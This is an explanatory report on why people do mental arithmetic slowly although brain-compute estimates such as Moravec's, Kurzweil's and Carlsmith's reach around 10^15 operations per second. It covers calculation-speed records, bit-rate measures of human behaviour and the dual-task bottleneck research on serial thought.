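# Why people calculate slowly with brains credited with 10^15 operations per second

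## The puzzle and the terms it needs

Mental calculation is arithmetic done in the head, without paper or a machine. Most adults can multiply a pair of two-digit numbers this way, but slowly, at about one small step per second or fewer. Yet since the 1950s various scientists have rated the brain like a computer, in operations per second, and a common figure is 10^15, or a million billion. A brain-compute estimate like this one is an estimate of how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does.

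Three estimates come up often. Hans Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, scaled up an estimate for the retina and put the whole brain at about 10^14 computer instructions per second. Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied the number of brain cells by the connections per cell and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a figure he called conservatively high. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed estimates for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software.

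Moravec himself noticed this oddity. In the caption to his chart of brains and computers, he rates the human capacity for general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, about fourteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below his rating for the brain.

### One sum, timed

Take 47 × 68. A person can split both numbers into tens and units and form four products:

- 40 × 60 = 2,400
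- 40 × 8 = 320
- 7 × 60 = 420
- 7 × 8 = 56

Three additions then combine the products: 2,400 + 320 = 2,720, 2,720 + 420 = 3,140, and 3,140 + 56 = 3,196. The whole calculation takes seven elementary steps. An elementary step is one single-digit product, or one addition of two digits or partial results, within a longer calculation. The zeros in 40 × 60 add little work to finding 4 × 6, so it counts as a single-digit product. The calculation rate is the number of elementary steps a person completes per second.

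Suppose the whole calculation takes 14 seconds, a rate of 0.5 steps per second. In that time, a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs 1.4 × 10^16, or 2 × 10^15 for every elementary step. The 14 seconds is an assumption for illustration, and the arithmetic is this report's own, as are later figures labelled "own calculation". The exact time hardly matters, because the brain of someone ten times faster would still perform 2 × 10^14 operations per step.

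A personal computer performs about 10 billion elementary arithmetic operations per second, according to *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient*, an article in the science magazine Nautilus. That is a hundred-thousandth of the brain's supposed 10^15, yet the computer needs less than a billionth of a second for the seven steps. The person takes about twenty billion times as long (own calculation).

On Kurzweil's figures, the brain's 2 × 10^15 operations per second come from a hundred trillion connections between brain cells, all working at once. Each connection performs only about 200 calculations per second, roughly ten million times slower than an electronic circuit. In the two seconds an elementary step takes, that is about 400 calculations per connection (own calculation). The total therefore doesn't imply that a brain can do 10^15 sums in a row, but it leaves open why so much simultaneous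 activity produces only one small result every two seconds.

### What the numbers count

A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its long output fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. How strongly a synapse affects the receiving neuron depends on the synapse's history, which is one way brains learn.

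None of that is arithmetic in any obvious sense, so anyone who wants to state the brain's speed in operations has to decide what to count. Carlsmith defines an operation as a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer can carry out and that the analyst treats as basic for the purpose at hand. The most common choice is to count one operation, or a few, each time a spike arrives at a synapse. But ion channels, the tiny pores in a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than spikes pass through synapses, so counting those events would give a much larger number for the same brain activity. The philosopher Paul Thagard, whose estimate Carlsmith lists, took proteins as the processors and arrived at 10^21 calculations per second. Ralph Merkle, in *Brain limits*, counted "analog adds" in the retina, scaled up, and arrived at 10^12 to 10^14. Their results differ partly because they disagreed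 about the brain and partly because they counted different things as operations.

Computers have better-defined units, though more than one. An instruction is a single command built into the machine, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or fetching another from memory. Moravec's unit is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so his 100 million MIPS are the 10^14 instructions per second above. One instruction does very little. Moravec says a robot vision program needs about 100 of them to detect a single edge or movement at one point of an image.

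A FLOP, or floating point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Carlsmith's 10^15 is in FLOP/s, or floating point operations per second. MIPS can't be converted to FLOP/s at a fixed rate, because many instructions involve no arithmetic, while a FLOP consists of a long series of simpler logical operations. To compare Moravec's figure with the others, Carlsmith had to assume that one of Moravec's calculations is equivalent to about one FLOP. This assumption is probably harmless in a comparison across fifteen orders of magnitude.

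The elementary step is a different kind of unit. It counts the results a person obtains, however much brain activity each one takes. In an extreme case given by Carlsmith, multiplying two 32-bit numbers (whole numbers up to about four billion) in the head uses many spikes and a lot of energy but amounts to a single FLOP. Similarly, 47 × 68 is seven elementary steps for a person and one FLOP for a computer. The figure of 2 × 10^15 is therefore a ratio of operations to elementary steps. Its size is surprising, but because the units differ, there was never any reason to expect it to equal one.

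Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does. He did not claim that the brain itself performs FLOPs, and his estimate does not depend on it. He compared his task to that of a builder who wants to put a brick bridge across a river and has only an existing steel bridge to learn from. The builder can become confident that 100,000 bricks would do what the steel does without knowing whether half as many would also be enough, and without finding any bricks in the steel bridge.

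Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) rates an animal, a brain or a machine by the power and memory of the smallest universal computer that could mimic its behaviour. A universal computer can carry out any procedure given to it as instructions, within its limits of speed and memory. On Moravec's view, a 100-million-MIPS computer with the right program could think like a human and could also imitate any other computer of its size, whereas a human cannot imitate a 100-million-MIPS computer. His rating therefore measures how hard it is for a computer to imitate a brain, while the calculation rate measures how well a brain imitates a computer. Both numbers can be right, but this doesn't explain why imitation should be so much harder in one direction. The explanation has to come from what goes on in the head during a sum.

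### Three readings of the gap

Slow calculation is part of a wider pattern. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collected measurements of typing, speech, memory contests, video games and laboratory tasks, and found that people act on roughly 10 bits of information per second (a bit is the information needed to settle one yes-or-no question with even odds). The senses take in around 10^9 bits per second, a hundred million times as much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the smaller number includes which key a typist presses, because that changes the text, but not slight differences in how hard they press it. Similarly, a count of elementary steps includes only what advances the sum.

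By this measure, mental multiplication is slow even by human standards. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so specifying which pair to multiply takes about 13 bits. Thirteen bits in 14 seconds is less than one bit per second (own calculation), compared with about ten for an expert typist. Something therefore seems to slow mental arithmetic beyond the general limit of 10 bits per second on human behaviour.

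Zheng and Meister also set a useful standard for explanations. A hypothesis that accounts for a factor of two might earn a publication, but it does nothing to a gap of a hundred million. The gap here is larger still, and it helps to write down where its size could come from. Let E be the factor by which the estimate overstates the brain's true rate of operations, f the fraction of the true operations that go to the sum, and W the number of those operations that the brain spends on each elementary step. Then, as a matter of bookkeeping (own calculation),

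E × (1/f) × W = 2 × 10^15.

There are three ways to make the left-hand side large, and each corresponds to a reading of the puzzle.

**The estimate is wrong.** On this reading, E is large because the brain can perform far fewer than 10^15 operations per second. This reading would gain support if estimates that start from different facts disagreed, such as one based on the number of synapses and one based on the computing power needed by programs that see as well as people do. Agreement would count against it, though less so if the estimates share an assumption. An overestimate can explain only part of the gap by itself. Cutting 10^15 to 10^12, the bottom of Merkle's range, still leaves 2 × 10^12 operations for each step. To close the gap completely, the whole brain would have to perform only one operation every two seconds, but a single typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer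 layer, fires a few spikes every second.

**Most of the brain is not working on the sum.** Here f is small. A person who multiplies 47 by 68 is also seeing, hearing, breathing and keeping upright. Brain scans during calculation could show which regions become more active, and studies of patients who lose arithmetic after damage to one region could show which are necessary. But a small f cannot fully explain the slowness either. Even in the unrealistic case where a single neuron did the entire sum, its equal share of 10^15 operations per second would be 10^4, or 20,000 operations for an elementary step lasting two seconds (own calculation).

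The fraction f may not have a well-defined value. Carlsmith had this problem when he tried to estimate what share of the visual cortex does the same job as an image-recognition program, and he compared the question to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Brain regions overlap in what they do, and a scan shows where activity changes but not which operations the answer needed.

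**The brain works on the sum very inefficiently.** In this case W is large, and finding that seven eights are fifty-six takes enormous numbers of operations. The inefficiency would lie in how the brain organises the work, rather than in the neurons themselves. Zheng and Meister considered whether poor neurons could explain slow behaviour and rejected the idea, because a single cortical neuron, even at its usual low firing rate, transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. They gave more weight to the difference between the senses, which process a whole scene in parallel, and central thought, which seems to take one thing at a time. Good neurons could still be very inefficient at arithmetic if they are arranged in a way that suits vision.

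To test for inefficiency, we would want to know whether a person recalls each product or works it out, what has to happen between one product and the next, and whether years of practice raise the calculation rate by a factor of two or a million. It would help even more to take another network that was not built as a calculator, but in which we can count every operation, and see how many it uses for the same calculation.

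Separating idleness from inefficiency is probably the hardest part, because a busy brain region may contribute nothing to the answer. One direct test is to give a person two sums at once. If the person could do both at full speed, the brain would have spare capacity for arithmetic that a single sum leaves unused. A failure would be harder to interpret. The first sum might already occupy all the machinery that can do arithmetic, or both sums might have to pass through a narrow stage that handles one step at a time and leaves the rest of the machinery idle.

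## How fast people calculate

Most adults take about a second to answer a problem from the multiplication table. Psychologists measure this as response time. *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, a large study of simple sums and products, defines response time as the time from when a problem appears until the person presses Enter, so it includes reading the digits and typing the answer as well as finding it.

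In *The Influence of verbalization on the pattern of cortical activation* (2012), about 36 people answered simple multiplication problems in 766 milliseconds on average and got 4.57% of them wrong. Subtraction took them 904 milliseconds, with twice as many errors. In a second session, they took 863 milliseconds to multiply numbers written as digits and 1,126 milliseconds to multiply numbers written as words, with almost the same error rate. The way a problem is written can therefore change the response time by about a quarter of a second.

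*Arithmetic in two languages* (2024) used a slightly different task, in which bilingual adults judged whether a given product was correct. They took 891 milliseconds when the numbers were small and 1,174 when they were large. The seven healthy volunteers who did the multiplication test in *Numerical Cognition after Brain Injury* (2023) were slower, averaging 1,775 milliseconds and getting 89% right. That sample is very small, and individuals vary a lot. One brain-injured patient in the same study averaged 932 milliseconds with a perfect score, while another took almost 30 seconds per problem.

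The time also depends on which digits people multiply. Larger digits take longer, multiplying a number by itself (4 × 4) is quicker, and products with a 5 are quicker than their size would suggest. On average, adults produce or check roughly 0.6 to 1.3 simple products per second (own calculation).

In a longer calculation, people also have to keep results in mind and combine them. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, 53 people, most of them students in Taiwan, had up to 50 seconds per question to multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers by a single digit. Multiplying a four-digit number by a single digit takes four products and three additions, the same seven elementary steps as 47 × 68. Someone who used all 50 seconds would complete 0.14 steps per second. At the speed of an isolated product, the seven steps would take between 5 and 12 seconds (own calculation). The 14 seconds assumed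 earlier for 47 × 68 lies between these extremes but has not been measured.

Errors also add up across steps. If an adult gets each of the seven steps in 47 × 68 wrong 4.57% of the time, the final answer is right about 72% of the time (own calculation).

### Experts

Competitive mental calculators work on much larger numbers, so comparing them with other adults requires a rule for counting steps. Multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit products, and combining them takes n² − 1 additions, for a total of 2n² − 1 steps. That is seven steps for two-digit numbers, as before, and 127 for eight-digit numbers. Adding k numbers of d digits each takes dk − 1 steps, including carries, so adding ten 10-digit numbers takes 99.

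Most competitors multiply by some form of the criss-cross method, which produces the answer one digit at a time, according to World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024). To multiply 47 × 68, a person first calculates 7 × 8 = 56, writes 6 and carries 5. Next, 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 + 5 = 79, so they write 9 and carry 7. Finally, 4 × 6 + 7 = 31, which gives 3,196. The method still takes four products and three additions, but the person never has to remember four products at once.

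The 14-year-old Indian calculator Aaryan Shukla holds many of the current records. Guinness World Records' *‘Human Calculator Kid’ shatters six world records with incredibly speedy mental maths* (2025) lists six that he set in one day in Dubai, including ten products of eight-digit numbers in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* gives 2 minutes 25.4 seconds for what seems to be the same performance, so one of the times is presumably a typing error. The table uses the slower time. The steps and rates were calculated for this report.

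| Person and task | Time per task | Steps | Steps per second | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults, one single-digit product | 0.8–1.8 s | 1 | 0.6–1.3 | Laboratory studies above |
| Ordinary adult, 47 × 68 | 14 s (assumed) | 7 | 0.5 | None |
| Zacharias Dase, 8-digit product, 19th century | 54 s | 127 | 2.4 | *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* |
| Mohammed Seghir Saïd, 8-digit products, 2006 | 78 s | 127 | 1.6 | *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* |
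| Shukla, 8-digit products, 2024 | 15.5 s | 127 | 8.2 | Guinness World Records |
| Shukla, 5-digit products, 2024 | 5.2 s | 49 | 9.5 | Guinness World Records |
| Ramon Abella Villa, adding 100 single digits, 2019 | 14.7 s | 99 | 6.7 | *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* |
| Jeonghee Lee, adding ten 10-digit numbers, 2014 | 10 s | 99 | 9.9 | *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* |
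| Shukla, adding ten 10-digit numbers, 2024 | 7.8 s | 99 | 12.7 | *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* |
| Shukla, adding 50 five-digit numbers, 2024 | 18.7 s | 249 | 13.3 | Guinness World Records |
| Shakuntala Devi, 13-digit product, 1980 (disputed) | 28 s | 311 | 11.1 | Guinness World Records |

Adults who aren't experts manage about one simple product per second, and probably less than one step per second in a longer calculation. The best human calculators today reach about ten operations per second. The figure sometimes given for humans in general, a few operations per second, fits only experts.

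Practice matters. Shukla started at age six and practises five or six hours a day. The record time for multiplying eight-digit numbers fell by a factor of five, from 13 minutes in 2006 to his time in 2024. But his fastest rate is only about 25 times the 0.5 steps per second assumed for an ordinary adult, which still leaves about 7.5 × 10^13 brain operations per step, down from 2 × 10^15 (own calculation).

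Even these rates somewhat overstate the experts' speed. The numbers stay on the screen throughout, and competitors can write down the digits of the answer in any order, so they have to remember less than someone who works out 47 × 68 with closed eyes. The best competitors also add several columns at once. Thirteen steps per second could then be six or seven additions of two-digit numbers, each practised until it feels like one step.

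Records are also the best of many attempts. At the 2024 World Cup, Shukla correctly multiplied 28 pairs of eight-digit numbers in ten minutes, or 5.9 steps per second. At another competition that year, Lee won the addition event by completing ten sums in 122.36 seconds, according to World Mental Calculation's *Memoriad 2024*. Her 2014 record was 100 seconds.

Accuracy separates experts from everyone else more than speed does. Each wrong answer at the World Cup cost a point, and Shukla's 28 correct products earned 25 points, so he got three of 31 wrong. If every step is equally likely to fail, he made one error in about 1,250 steps. At the laboratory error rate of 4.57% per step, a person would multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly about once in 380 attempts (own calculation).

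The speed doesn't carry over to every kind of sum, either. The World Cup included surprise tasks for which competitors had to improvise a method. One gave them ten minutes to calculate differences between two products of five-digit numbers, such as (13579 × 86420) − (31415 × 27182). Each question takes 99 steps. Shukla needs about five seconds for a single five-digit product, yet only two competitors, Boris Quach and Andy Robertshaw, solved as many as two questions correctly. Counting only correct answers, they managed 0.33 steps per second, no faster than an ordinary adult (own calculation). In another surprise task, which combined two-digit products, Shukla got all 30 questions right. Each question had four products, so he took at most five seconds per product.

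Shakuntala Devi's feat is the hardest to judge. On 18 June 1980 the Indian calculator multiplied 7,686,369,774,870 by 2,465,099,745,779 in 28 seconds. The Computer Department at Imperial College London had picked the numbers at random. Guinness World Records lists the feat with a warning that some experts don't believe it. They argue that she outperformed every other supervised prodigy by so much that the supervision must have been faulty. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* points out that the first number ends in zero, so this was really a 12-digit number times a 13-digit one, or 311 steps.

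At 11.1 steps per second, Devi would have been almost five times as fast as Dase. Shukla's speed has since made that more plausible, but his rate drops as the numbers get longer, from 9.5 steps per second with five digits to 8.2 with eight, and Devi's numbers were longer still. Modern records also require ten correct answers in a row, whereas Devi did a single calculation. Some doubt seems reasonable, but even if her feat is accepted, the top human rate is still around ten steps per second.

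### Calculation on paper

Dase also multiplied two 100-digit numbers in his head in 8 hours 45 minutes, a rate of 0.6 steps per second. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss thought a skilled person with pencil and paper could have done it in about half the time, which is still only 1.3 steps per second (own calculation).

Paper lets a person carry on for much longer, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. In 1873 the English amateur mathematician William Shanks published π to 707 decimal places, calculated by hand. The digits after the 527th were wrong, and nobody found out until D. F. Ferguson recalculated π in the 1940s. Shanks's method needed about 650 terms to reach 707 places. Each term takes two long divisions and an addition or subtraction, on numbers that average about 350 digits. At one step per digit, this comes to roughly 700,000 steps, or 190 hours at one step per second (own calculation).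 At the laboratory error rate Shanks would have made over 30,000 mistakes, so he must have avoided or corrected nearly all of them.

### Calculation in bits

Steps per second can't be compared directly with reading or typing speeds, so Daniel Timms, who performs and writes about mental calculation, converted several records into bits in World Mental Calculation's *Fastest Possible Processing Speed of the Human Brain* (2019). He started from the Hick-Hyman law, a finding in psychology that the time for a simple operation grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. By this measure, picking one answer out of 50 counts as log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits.

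For an addition such as 47 + 8, Timms assumes that the person first recalls 7 + 8 = 15. There are 55 possible pairs of digits if order doesn't matter, or 46 if all additions of zero count as one, and he uses 50 as a compromise, which gives log₂ 50, or 5.64 bits. About half the time the person must also raise the next digit by one, which adds half of log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits, for a total of 7.30 bits per addition. Timms counts 100 additions in a sum of ten 10-digit numbers, so Lee, who needed ten seconds, processed 73 bits per second.

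Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 recalled products at 5.64 bits each and 63 larger additions at 15 bits each, or 1,306 bits in total. Marc Jornet Sanz, who held the record in 2019, took 16.23 seconds, which is 80 bits per second. Timms made a small mistake in adding 5.64, 5.64 and 3.32, which come to 14.6 bits rather than 15, but correcting it only lowers the rate to 79. By the same method, Shukla's later records come to 93 bits per second for addition and 82 for multiplication, while a person who does 47 × 68 in 14 seconds processes fewer than 5 (own calculation).

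Timms thought his results supported an estimate from psychology that the brain can process at most about 60 bits per second. This is doubtful because the number of bits depends on the method he assumes a person uses. A reader of World Mental Calculation worked out that extracting a square root to eight figures takes about 615 bits by a standard method, or more than 100 bits per second at the record speed of the time. Shukla has since averaged 3.4 seconds per root, which would be about 180 bits per second (own calculation).

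The brain may have no limit near 60, but it is at least as likely that the fastest competitors skip some of the assumed steps. Some evidence for this comes from contests in which people name the weekday for a given date. Another reader, who competes in them, said he had memorised a code for each of 500 years. This saves him an addition and cuts the work from 26 bits per date to 22, although the task is the same.

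Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by counting only the information that affects the outcome of a task, regardless of method, and they arrive at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, presses ten keys a second, and each letter carries only about one bit because English text is so predictable. The rates they list range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough typical value.

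The same approach also works for arithmetic. The sum of ten random 10-digit numbers contains about 35 bits of information. Shukla calculates it in 7.8 seconds, a rate of 4.5 bits per second. Counting the digits he reads instead of the answer gives about 330 bits, or 42 bits per second, close to the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading English (28 to 45). His rate is therefore 4.5, 42 or 93 bits per second, depending on whether we count the answer, the digits read or the intermediate steps (own calculation).

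The figure of 10^9 bits per second for the senses comes mainly from the eye. Each of its six million cone cells, which respond to light, can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. But the retina compresses this signal before it leaves the eye, and the optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second. The ratio of input to behaviour is therefore 10^7 when input is measured at the optic nerve, instead of 10^8.

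### Objections to the slow figure

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking or recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply to Zheng and Meister in 2025.

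Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the question, estimated that human posture conveys about 465 bits per second. It based this on 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, sampled ten times a second. The estimate is probably too high even for those 14 groups, because it treats each group's position as independent of the other groups' positions and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Zheng and Meister's estimate for typing would also be several times higher if they had ignored how predictable English is.

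Sauerbrei's point seems right about the brain as a whole, but the signals that keep a person upright aren't used to work out a sum, so they don't make arithmetic any faster. Sauerbrei himself found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

Others object that people take in far more of a scene than they can report. Zheng and Meister reply that the feeling of seeing rich detail everywhere is largely an illusion, since vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze. They mention one experiment in which a person seemed to memorise random dot patterns at about 100 bits per second, but no later study has supported it, and it would change their estimate by only a factor of ten. The dispute hardly matters for arithmetic, because the problem is a few digits on a screen and seeing them in more detail wouldn't give the answer.

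Unconscious calculation is a more relevant possibility, but response times already reflect it, because any unconscious work that helps with a sum makes the answer arrive sooner. A conscious account of the steps, by contrast, could miss a great deal. Shukla says he can't describe what happens in his head because it is too fast for thought.

For arithmetic, the remaining objection is that Zheng and Meister's measure counts too little. The measure seems fair for typing, because the text is the whole point. But most of the work in a sum goes into intermediate results, which the measure ignores because they never appear in the answer. Including them by Timms's method raises Shukla's rate from 4.5 to 93 bits per second, but his eyes still take in about ten million times as much as that (own calculation).

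## What the brain does during a multiplication

Someone multiplying 47 by 68 mentally has to read the digits, choose a procedure, find four products, remember them, add them with any carries and say the answer. Psychologists usually time the whole calculation, so most of what they know about individual stages comes from simpler tasks.

### From the digits to the answer

Seeing the digits is fast. In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) describe recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the first visual area of the cortex responded 41 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Reading a number takes longer, because the reader has to treat the 4 in 47 as four tens. According to *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion*, the reader binds each digit to its decimal role, then works out how much each digit is worth and merges the amounts. If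 the binding fails during 47 × 68, 40 × 8 can come out as 32 and the answer as 2,908 instead of 3,196.

The reader then needs a procedure, such as splitting both numbers into tens and units or subtracting 3 × 68 = 204 from 50 × 68 = 3,400. The choice is hard to time because it leaves no outward sign, but it affects every later step. Hunter (1962) recorded an expert calculator and found that the same problem took about the same time on different occasions if the expert used the same method. For one problem involving 752, the expert treated the number as 8 × 94 and did the two divisions together. Procedures and arithmetic facts seem to depend on partly different brain regions. Some patients with brain damage can no longer recall the multiplication table but still know how to do long multiplication, and others show the opposite pattern.

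Each product then takes about a second. The laboratory averages include reading and answering, so the recall itself must be shorter. The typical error is to recall a neighbouring entry in the multiplication table. *Number Representation and Arithmetic in the Human Brain* (Volk and Parhami, 2020), a review written for computer engineers, gives the example of 7 × 8 = 63, which people are slower to reject and more likely to accept because 63 is 7 × 9. In our multiplication, that error would give 3,203. Seeing two numbers also tends to bring their sum to mind involuntarily, so 15 may compete with 56 as well.

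In *Neural Correlates of Simple and Complex Mental Calculation*, Zago and colleagues (2001) measured blood flow in the brain, which rises where neurons work harder. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a mildly radioactive substance in the blood. The volunteers rested, read digits, recalled simple facts such as 2 × 4, and worked out products such as 32 × 24. Recalling a fact activated a circuit in the left hemisphere more than reading digits did. This circuit links the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, with the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. The researchers think it is left over from counting on fingers in childhood. The left anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, and the right side of the cerebellum were also more active, probably because they help with naming.

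The main language areas were less active during recall than at rest. This seems to conflict with the common view, which Volk and Parhami share, that people store multiplication facts in close connection with language. But people at rest often talk to themselves silently, so a language area could help recall 2 × 4 and still be less active than at rest. The scans are therefore stronger evidence that the parietal and premotor regions contribute to recall than that the language areas don't.

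Recalled products go into working memory, a small store that holds intermediate results for some seconds. On average, people can repeat back about seven unrelated items, such as digits. The four products of 47 × 68 have twelve digits in total, too many for most people to hold at once. A person who adds each product to a running total as it arrives has to hold at most seven digits, such as 2,720 and 420, if the problem itself stays in view (own calculation). The typical error at this stage is losing the running total and having to start again.

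In the PET study, calculating products such as 32 × 24 activated all the regions that recall did, plus two other networks. One connects parietal and frontal regions on the left and probably holds the digits as a kind of picture. The other is in the lower part of the temporal lobes on both sides and seems to support mental imagery. One brain-damaged patient who could repeat back only two digits could still reliably add two three-digit numbers, so at least some people can calculate with very little memory for spoken numbers.

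Adding also has hidden steps, so one elementary step of a calculation may consist of several smaller ones. In *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* (Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues, 2017), adults pointed to the result of a single-digit addition or subtraction on a number line. Their fingers first moved towards the larger number, then veered slowly towards the answer. Metcalfe (2010) notes that Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic additions by some procedure rather than by recall, for example by turning 7 + 4 into 7 + 3 + 1.

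Carries make addition slower. Volk and Parhami report that single-digit additions take longest when one of the numbers is 9, which produces a carry when added to anything except zero. In 47 × 68, the only carry occurs when adding 2,720 and 420, because seven hundreds and four hundreds make eleven hundreds. A person who forgets the carry gets 2,140 instead of 3,140, and a final answer of 2,196 instead of 3,196.

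Speaking the answer takes about two seconds at a normal pace and relies on speech areas in the frontal lobe. Because people say the thousands first, the person can't safely start speaking until the additions are nearly done. After two products the running total begins with a 2, but the answer begins with a 3.

Multiplying 47 × 68 involves four single-digit products, which would take 3 to 7 seconds in total if each took as long as it does on its own. That leaves at least half of the assumed 14 seconds for three additions, giving the answer, and whatever has to happen between steps (own calculation).

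### Why the steps run one after another

Arithmetic itself sets some of the order, since nobody can add two products before finding them. But the four products don't depend on each other. A machine with enough multipliers could find all four at once, then add 2,400 + 320 and 420 + 56 at the same time, and finally add 2,720 + 476. The seven steps would fit into three rounds. If we ignore carries, multiplying two ten-digit numbers this way would take about eight rounds instead of 199 steps (own calculation).

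People don't seem able to do this, and the main evidence comes from experiments in which they do two simple tasks at almost the same time. In a typical design, a person hears a high or low tone and presses a key with one hand, and a fraction of a second later sees a shape and presses a key with the other hand. The second response is late whenever the second task begins before the first is finished, even though the tasks use different senses and hands and neither needs the other's result. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

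The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving, deciding and moving, and allows only one decision at a time. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, deciding 300 and moving 100, so either task alone takes 500. If the second stimulus comes 100 milliseconds after the first, the person has perceived it at 200 milliseconds. But the first decision lasts until 400, so the second decision ends at 700 and the second response comes at 800. That is 700 milliseconds after the second stimulus instead of 500 (own calculation with assumed durations).

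Later experiments have complicated this picture, but the bottleneck remains. *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition but time-multiplexed evidence incorporation* describes experiments in which people made two decisions about the same display of random dots. They took in the evidence for both decisions in parallel for about a tenth of a second, but then used it for one decision at a time, switching between the two. A temporary store held the evidence for the waiting decision.

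*Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference* tracked brain activity during two tasks with magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The brain processed the two tasks in parallel for about 500 milliseconds before they began to interfere with each other. Processes in the first task then became shorter, and those in the second became longer or started later. If the second task simply waited in a queue behind the first, the first shouldn't change at all. The results also contradict the main rival theory, in which the tasks share a pool of capacity.

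If people can't do two sums at once, either the first sum occupies all the brain's machinery for arithmetic or both sums must pass through a shared stage with limited capacity. These findings make the second explanation more likely, because pressing a key in response to a tone can't use much of the brain, yet it delays an unrelated decision about a shape. An experiment with two actual sums would give more direct evidence. Imaging of people doing two simple tasks at once shows that both tasks use parietal and premotor cortex, the anterior insula and the cerebellum, much the same regions as arithmetic does.

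Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, attribute the narrow stage to the brain's flexibility. Within a minute, a person can learn to press the left key for a high tone and then learn the reverse. The brain can't have a dedicated connection for every such rule, so they propose a shared network, the router, that temporarily links what the person perceives to what the rule requires. If the router opened two links at once, signals could end up in the wrong place, so the groups of neurons that set up competing links inhibit each other.

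They tested the idea in a computer simulation built from groups of 80 to 640 spiking neurons. A stimulus raised the sensory neurons' firing rate from about 2 spikes per second to about 40. Activity in the router then climbed until it reached a threshold and triggered a response. When a second stimulus came 100 milliseconds after the first, the sensory neurons responded almost normally, but the router didn't start processing the second stimulus while it was still processing the first. The simulation reproduced the average and spread of the delays seen in human experiments. This shows that such a network could cause the bottleneck, but the researchers had built in the competition and the order of the tasks, and the network didn't do any arithmetic.

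Unlike two unrelated tasks, the steps of a calculation also have to pass results from one to the next. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, studied this with a very simple calculation. Volunteers saw a digit, added or subtracted two, and said whether the result was larger or smaller than five. Across four experiments, Sackur and Dehaene timed the answers, made people respond at set moments, and showed digits too briefly for people to see them consciously.

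The two operations ran roughly in sequence, but the comparison seemed to start before the addition had finished. At first it used the digit on the screen instead of the sum. If the digit is 4 and the task is to add two, an early comparison gives "smaller", while the correct answer is "larger" because the result is 6. Starting early therefore doesn't reliably save time, since the brain may have to overrule a wrong answer. People could also carry out either operation on a digit they hadn't consciously seen, but they couldn't chain the two. This makes it unlikely that a long multiplication could run unconsciously at high speed.

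Chaining mental operations adds time of its own. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) compared two quick, independent tasks done in a row with two in which the second needed the result of the first. The chained tasks took longer, beyond the ordinary delay of doing two things in sequence, and their times varied more. *The Brain's Router* puts chained operations in general at 100 to 500 milliseconds per step.

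Most of the slowness must come from how long each step takes rather than from the bottleneck. Without the bottleneck, 47 × 68 would take three rounds instead of seven steps, which is only 2.3 times as fast if each round lasts as long as a step. Even for ten-digit numbers, the calculation would be only about 25 times as fast.

### The human Turing machine

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He modelled it on a person calculating. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues ask how a brain whose neurons work in parallel could behave like a Turing machine. To answer this, they borrow the idea of a production from psychology, a rule made of a condition and an action.

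For 7 × 8, one such rule might be "if two digits are in mind and their product is not, recall the product". At any moment many rules compete. Each rule has a group of neurons whose activity rises as support for the rule comes in from the senses and working memory. The groups inhibit each other until one reaches a threshold and sets off a burst of activity across much of the brain, which carries out the rule's action. Here, the action puts 56 into working memory. This change favours a different rule, such as "if a product and a running total are in mind, add them", and the groups compete again.

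Zylberberg and colleagues estimate that each cycle takes 100 to 250 milliseconds. ACT-R, a computer model of human thought, uses an average of 200 milliseconds. At that pace, multiplying 47 × 68 in 14 seconds would take about 70 cycles, or ten per elementary step (own calculation). Ten is plausible if a person has to find the right digits, recall a fact, check its place value, store the result and work out what comes next, but nobody has counted the cycles.

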